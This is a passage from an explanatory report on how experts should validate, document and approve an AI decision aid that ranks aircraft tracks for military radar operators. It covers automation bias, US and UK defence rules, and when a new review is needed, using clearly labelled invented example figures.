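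In one scenario in *ALIGN* (2025), a thief has more serious injuries than the person who tried to stop him. The unmodified system treats the thief first. A version set to give weight to "moral desert", or what people deserve, treats the other person first. A medic who shares that view might delegate more readily to the second version, even though it treats the less seriously injured person first.

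An aid's agreement is also less informative when the aid resembles the operator. Suppose an operator picks the more urgent of two tracks correctly 80% of the time. An equally accurate adviser whose mistakes are independent of the operator's will agree with the operator on 68% of pairs. When they agree, they will be right 94% of the time (0.64/0.68). An aid that copies the operator perfectly will always agree, but they will still be right only 80% of the time. The operator would probably find the copy more convincing, although it provides no new information.

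The aircraft aid learned from operators' choices, so it has some of this weakness. Operators may trust it because it ranks tracks as they would, even where they share a mistaken belief. Matching operators' choices is easier to defend for decisions that depend on values, provided the organisation is willing to endorse those values.

### What an "expert validated" label can do

The aircraft experiments also tested a description much like a validation label. Some participants read that the AI or analyst had "undergone extensive testing and training" for the task, and others read that testing was still under way. Members of the public who read the first description changed their answers after AI advice more often, by 1.7 percentage points. The description made little difference among people whose general trust in AI was below average.

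Information about the adviser's testing had a larger effect on the cadets, who changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when they read that the adviser was well tested and in 4.6% when they read that it was not. These figures combine AI and human advisers. The paper's text and summary table give different figures for how often cadets changed their answers overall, so the ratio between the two percentages is safer to use than the exact values.

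Cadets relied more on the adviser described as "tested", although the researchers had randomised whether the advice was right, so the description had no connection with accuracy. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as a sign of good calibration, because the cadets responded to evidence of testing. Well-tested advice usually is better outside an experiment, but these cadets were responding only to a description, as would an operator who sees "expert validated" on a screen.

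Such a label can easily cover more than the experts checked. The aircraft panel reviewed the weights and a set of sample tracks. It did not check the radar, the program that calculates deviation from a route, or how the aid behaves under jamming, but the label would stay on the screen regardless. "Validated" may also suggest that the experts approved everything, even if they left some disagreements unresolved. If the label leads operators to follow the aid 90% of the time instead of 60%, as in the earlier example, their overall results will improve while their results under jamming get worse. Managers who look only at the average would conclude that the label was working.

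A good record can also lead users to rely too much on a system. A review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors with constantly accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Expert corrections that remove common faults may therefore leave operators less prepared for rare ones.

### What operators need to know

Operators need specific statements about what the experts checked and what they found. For the corrected aircraft aid, these could be:

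| Subject | Statement |
|---|---|
| Tested conditions | Six experts reviewed the weights, and the developers tested the ranking on routine watches. Nobody has tested it under jamming. |
| Known errors | The aid does not know whether an aircraft has ignored radio calls or turned towards the defended area. At its current threshold, it never highlights an aircraft exactly on its route. |
| Unresolved disagreements | The aid ranks some slow aircraft off their routes above near, fast aircraft on their routes. The reviewers chose the opposite order. |

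An operator with seconds to decide will not consult a document, so the display should show each warning beside the tracks it applies to. If the radar detects jamming, for example, the aid could stop ranking the affected tracks. Pointing out unusual cases helped in the apartment-price experiments, but warnings should be rare enough that operators still notice them.

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, recommend reducing over-reliance through training and organisational processes as well as design. Training on the aid should include tracks that it ranks wrongly, so that operators practise overruling it before they have to on watch.

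The developers can then test whether the information improves calibration. They record each operator's choice between two tracks, show what the aid recommends and see whether the operator changes it. Looking only at cases where the operator first disagreed with the aid, invented results might be:

| What operators see | Follow the aid when it is right | Follow the aid when it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
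| Ranking only | 70% | 50% |
| Ranking and an "expert validated" label | 85% | 75% |
| Ranking and specific warnings | 80% | 30% |

If the aid is right in 60% of these disagreements, operators who see only the ranking choose correctly 62% of the time. The label lowers this to 61%, and the warnings raise it to 76%. In a questionnaire about trust, operators would probably rate the aid highest when it carried the label.

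## Approving the model for defence use

An official now has to decide whether operators may use the corrected aircraft aid. DoD calls this person or organisation the accreditation authority. The official has probably never met the panel or read the log, so must rely on a written record. If the record contains only a statement that six experts found the model acceptable, the official can't tell how carefully they reviewed it.

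### What the record should contain

DoD requires a validation record to include at least the model's version, intended use and acceptance criteria, and the sources and dates of its data. The record must also name the people or organisation responsible for the checks, describe the results, including limitations, risks and assumptions, and state who made the final decision.

A record could meet this minimum and still leave out most of what matters about an expert review. The official also needs:

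- the experts' roles, and whether any of them built the model, supplied its data or work for its sponsor
- their judgements from before they saw the model, with dates showing that the developers had already frozen it
- each important disagreement, its cause and what the developers did about it, including those they left alone
- every edit, with the old values, the new values and the reason
- the scenario results, the pass mark and who chose the scenarios
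- the conditions that nobody tested
- any dissent, in the dissenter's own words.

Dissent needs special protection because the developers usually write the record and want approval. An expert who objects should be able to write directly to the approving official, so that the objection isn't hidden in a panel average.

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), which addresses US defence, organises records around explicit claims, each supported by an argument and evidence. One claim might be that the aid ranks tracks on routine watches much as experienced operators would, with the choices of operators from another unit as evidence. This format makes gaps easy to see, because a claim about jamming would have no evidence next to it.

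### An invented record for the aircraft aid

Every entry in this record is invented:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Order unidentified tracks for a trained operator to examine, on routine watches at one radar site. The aid should match operators' priorities. It does not identify hostile aircraft or choose targets. |
| Version | 2, fitted to routine watches only |
| Experts | Four operators and two supervisors. Three of the operators had made decisions in the log. None of the six worked for the developers. |
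| Judgements before seeing the model | Importance of nearness 0.40, speed 0.20, deviation 0.40, recorded after the developers froze version 1 |
| Resolved disagreement | Version 1 gave speed an importance of 0.40, because instructors had made most intruders in exercises fast. |
| Unresolved disagreement | The aid ranks some slow aircraft off their routes above near, fast aircraft on their routes. The panel chose the opposite order. |
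| Edits | Removed the exercise entries, three-quarters of the log. Refitted with the panel's importance figures as a prior. |
| Independent test | Five operators from another unit judged 48 new pairs of routine tracks. The aid agreed with the majority on 42 (88%). The pass mark was 80%. |
| Scenarios | 20 scenarios from five scripts. The aid put the most urgent track first in 16. |
| Failures | All four came from the script with a near, fast aircraft on its route. |
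| Untested conditions | Jamming, other radar sites, more than 30 tracks at once |
| Dissent | One supervisor opposes approval: "An intruder on a filed route would never light up." |

The official should read the entries together. The aid succeeded in 80% of the scenario runs because it passed every version of four scripts and failed every version of the fifth. That failure, the unresolved disagreement and the supervisor's objection all concern aircraft on their routes, so they probably reflect one real fault.

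The result of the independent test is encouraging, but the test covered only 48 pairs. The true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 75% to 94%, so it may be below the pass mark. The panel's approval adds little evidence, because the developers used the panel's own figures to refit the model.

### What US rules require

Under Instruction 5000.61, US defence organisations must verify and validate models throughout their life cycles and accredit each one for a specific intended use. DoD defines a model broadly enough to include a mathematical representation of a process, so a formula for how operators order tracks seems to qualify. However, the instruction does not mention machine learning.

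DoD validation draws on expert knowledge mainly through a "referent", a codified body of knowledge about whatever the model represents. The panel's written answers could serve as one. Defence organisations must also provide expertise for one another's validation work on request. The Defense Intelligence Agency has the final say on whether a model represents foreign forces accurately, so if the developers tested the aid against simulated enemy aircraft, the agency's judgement of the simulation would outrank the panel's.

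DoD wants the effort put into expert review to reflect the importance and risk of the model's use, but it does not specify how to choose experts or what to ask them. A separate DoD manual, *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024), covers models used in operational and live-fire testing.

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), applies only to weapon systems. It would probably not cover an aid that only suggests which track to look at first, on a display not connected to a weapon.

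The same software could fall under the directive if somebody connected it to a weapon. The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes functions that cue potential targets to operators or prioritise selected targets, as long as the operator still decides what to engage. If a missile battery used the aid's ranking to cue targets to its crew, the aid would be part of a semi-autonomous weapon.

The developers would then have to test the whole system in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt. They would also need technology and data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". A readable model makes this easier, but the directive does not require domain experts to compare a model's parameters with their own judgement.

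Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, but semi-autonomous weapons do not. The Deputy Secretary can waive this review in cases of urgent military need, but the waiver does not cover the directive's separate section on testing.

### What UK rules require

The UK's main policy on military AI explicitly covers decision aids. The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, gives examples such as tools that develop courses of action or allocate tasks. Staff have to do whatever the policy says they "must" do, while "should" marks recommended practice. Several of its provisions bear on expert review:

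| Provision | Status |
|---|---|
| Senior leaders review ethical risks and keep evidence for their decisions, with advice from suitably qualified people | Must |
| Users take part in developing and testing the system, including after retraining | Must |
| Developers keep separate data for training, testing and independent verification | Must |
| Developers design models that people can interpret well enough for the context | Should |
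| A subject-matter expert checks the output when it supports important or risky decisions | Should |
| Staff identify other sources of information when AI advises an operator | Should |

The expert check in the fifth row covers the model's output during use, not its parameters before approval. The ministry accepts that people may be unable to explain a machine-learning system's individual decisions, and relies on testing to establish the overall risk. An official could therefore approve an opaque model that had tested well.

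The level of approval depends on the risk. The most serious cases go to the ministry's Second Permanent Under-Secretary or, exceptionally, to ministers, while each defence organisation handles its own minor cases. The ministry rates the risk that remains if all the safeguards work as intended. If the main safeguard is an operator who can overrule the aid, the approving official should ask for evidence that operators overrule it when it is wrong, because they may rely on it too much.

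In its cover note, the ministry called the policy an "aiming point or ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools were still in development. The ministry must review the policy at least every two years, so a review is due by November 2026.

Neither country's rules specify how many experts are needed, or require domain experts to be independent of the developers or to record their judgements before they see the model. An official who wants these safeguards has to ask for them when the project starts.

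### The US push for speed in 2026

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that made speed a priority. The Department of War (2026), as the department now calls itself, wants the latest AI models in use within 30 days of their public release and will make this a primary criterion for buying models. The strategy lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" it aims to eliminate. It also creates a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by statute.

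The strategy does not name Instruction 5000.61 or Directive 3000.09, but the board could probably waive much of what they require because both are departmental policies. It could not waive the Federal Records Act, which requires the department to keep its validation results. A team that the board excused from validating a model might therefore still have to keep any validation records it had already made.

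The 30-day target applies to the large general-purpose models that AI companies release, not to small formulas like the aircraft aid's. But one of the strategy's seven lead projects is developing AI agents for battle management and decision support, and these agents will probably run on such models. Each new version of a model could change the agents' advice in ways the experts have not reviewed.

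Hegseth argues for speed because he sees delay as dangerous too. In Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he describes barriers to testing, data sharing and contracting as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". The strategy goes further, stating that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It proposes giving operators AI and collecting their feedback within days.

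Withholding a good aid does lead to avoidable mistakes. If an operator makes 200 choices a week and an aid would raise the share of correct ones from 80% to 86%, each week of delay means 12 more mistakes. But this is true only if the aid helps, which the tests are meant to establish. The first version of the aircraft aid would have drawn operators' attention to airliners. Feedback from operators can reveal faults like that quickly, but it will be slow to reveal faults that appear only under jamming or in other rare conditions.

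The legal commentary *Governance as a “Blocker”* criticises the strategy for assuming that more oversight must mean less speed. It argues that the board makes baseline governance requirements negotiable, and that the strategy's "any lawful use" contract terms shift responsibility for managing risk from suppliers to the government. The criticism of the board seems fair, since a team that can seek a waiver has less reason to plan a full review. But the strategy does not abolish testing, and the board's effect will depend on which requirements it waives and whether it records its reasons.

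Two months later, in March, the department asked industry for faster ways to test AI. The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, partnered with the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to call for an evaluation system named MYSTIC DEPOT (DefenseScoop, 2026). The system is meant to assess new models against government benchmarks as companies release them. According to the defence journalist Peck, it is also meant to simulate stress and failing networks, and to attack the models with hostile prompts.

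The call is especially relevant to decision aids because it concerns whether people and AI together do better than either alone. That comparison was missing from the headline results of the Air Force's DASH experiments. Experts would assess workload, usability and mission performance, but the published requirements do not mention them checking a model's parameters or reasoning. Suppliers had until 24 March to respond.

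A system like this could make expert review much faster if the experts recorded their judgements in advance. Suppose a panel has already judged 1,000 scenarios, and a new version of a model changes the recommendation in 50 of them. Software can find those 50 and compare them with the panel's answers, so the experts only have to examine the changes that look wrong. The review could then fit within 30 days. The organisers would have to keep the scenarios secret and replace some of them regularly, or suppliers could tune their models to pass.

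### The official's four options

The official can do more than accept or reject the aid:

| Decision | When it makes sense | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | The evidence covers all the conditions in the intended use | Users may extend the approval to conditions nobody tested |
| Approve for limited conditions | The aid works well in some conditions and the software can recognise them | Operators may forget or ignore limits that the software does not enforce |
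| Run alongside existing practice | The aid looks promising but important evidence is missing | Operators wait longer for any benefit |
| Refuse | The aid has a serious fault, or nobody can test it adequately | Existing practice may be worse |

The comparison with existing practice matters for all four. The Ministry of Defence allows its staff to argue that an AI system's risk is no greater than that of the technology or people it replaces. It also recognises that some systems will be too hard to assure, and forbids staff to adopt them.

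The record supports, at most, approving the aircraft aid for limited conditions. The official could allow it on routine watches at the one site, and require the developers to switch off highlighting and leave the disputed pairs of tracks unranked. The software should also stop ranking tracks when the radar detects jamming. The approval should expire after a fixed period, such as six months, so that somebody has to look at the evidence again.

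The dissenting supervisor would probably prefer to run the aid alongside existing practice. The aid would rank live tracks without showing operators the result, and the developers would compare its ranking with the operators' choices. If operators faced a choice like the disputed one three times a week, the developers would need 20 weeks to collect 60 examples. This trial would not test whether operators rely on the aid too much, since they would never see its advice. A second stage could add the earlier test of whether operators follow the aid when it is wrong.

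If the official refuses approval, they should record what evidence would change the decision. Otherwise the developers may spend months improving the wrong part of the model.

### Events that require a new review

An approval covers one version of a model for one use. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, from a Washington think tank, warns that a system that tested well can fail six months into operational use, because the data, the adversary or the operational context has changed. The official should therefore list in advance the events that will trigger a new review:

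| Event | What may no longer be true | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | The experts have read the current weights | The comparison with their recorded judgements, and all earlier scenarios |
| New sensors | A score means what it did before | Questions about the range of each criterion, and tests with the new data |
| A changed adversary | The criteria still indicate urgency | Scenarios written by people who know the new tactics |
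| A new group of users | Operators know when to overrule the aid | Training, and the test of when operators follow its advice |

For retraining, the Ministry of Defence requires tests of both new and existing behaviour, because a model can lose abilities it had before.

A new sensor can change the ranking even if nobody changes a weight. Suppose a new radar sees further, so the developers stretch the nearness scale from 100 km to 200 km but keep the corrected weights. The table compares Track 3, the near, fast aircraft on its route, with a slow aircraft 90 km away (speed 0.2, deviation 0.7):

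| Track | Score with a 100 km range | Score with a 200 km range |
|---|---|---|
| Track 3, 10 km away | 0.405 | 0.415 |
| Slow aircraft off its route, 90 km away | 0.265 | 0.535 |

The distant aircraft moves above Track 3 in the ranking and its score crosses the highlighting threshold of 0.50, although neither aircraft has changed position. Reviewers who checked only for changed weights would miss this.

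An adversary can change tactics in response to the aid. If they learned that the aid never highlights aircraft that stay on their routes, they could file a flight plan and follow it. Under Directive 3000.09, reasons for a new senior review of an approved autonomous weapon include substantial changes to expected countermeasures, algorithms, missions, operating environments or targets. The directive does not apply this list to decision aids, but an official could easily adopt it for them.

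The same risk affects who may read the validation record, since an opponent could use the untested conditions and known faults it lists. DoD wants organisations to share validation results, so the official may have to restrict some entries. Operators still need the warnings that apply to their work.

Other changes happen gradually, with no event to trigger a review. The Ministry of Defence requires staff to monitor AI performance "at an appropriate rate" but does not specify an interval, so the official should set one. For the aircraft aid, operators could judge 200 sampled pairs of tracks each month. If they disagreed with the aid on 25 pairs in the first month and 45 in a later one, the developers should investigate, because chance would produce a difference that large only about once in 100 times. Operators should judge each pair before they see the aid's ranking. Otherwise, they might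 agree with the aid more often because they had come to over-rely on it, and its accuracy would seem to be improving.
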